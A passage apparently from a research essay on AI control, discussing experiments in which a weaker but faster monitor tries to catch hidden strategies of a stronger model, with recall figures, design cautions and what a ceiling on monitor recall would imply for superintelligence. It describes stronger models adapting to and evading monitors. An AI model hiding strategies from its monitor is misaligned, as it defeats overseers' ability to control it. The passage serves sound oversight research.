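| 10,000 | 97.5% | 85.0% |

At a tenfold advantage, the two are identical. At a hundredfold advantage they differ by six percentage points, so researchers would need at least a few hundred hidden strategies at each speed to tell them apart.

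They would also have to hold the rate of false stops constant, since a monitor can catch everything by always raising an alarm. The stronger model should know about the monitor and have a chance to adapt to it and to its own slowness. Otherwise the experiment would have the same flaw as the StarCraft games, in which the slowed model kept playing as though it were fast.

A ceiling on a monitor's performance could have causes other than a lack of understanding. Xu's monitors improved greatly when given a clearer instruction or a second run for comparison, although the models were no more capable. Before attributing a ceiling to the gap in ability, researchers should let the monitor run its own tests, and vary its instructions and how it uses its time.

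Finding no ceiling would be harder to interpret. Researchers can count the missed strategies only if they know all the strategies, which is possible for today's models but might not be for a superintelligence. It would help to repeat the experiment with several pairs of models, each further apart in ability than the last. If the ceiling fell as the gap widened, Leong's monitor would probably miss many of a superintelligence's strategies. If recall kept rising with speed at every gap, the results would show how much faster the monitor had to run for each increase in the gap, and whether any computer could run it that fast.
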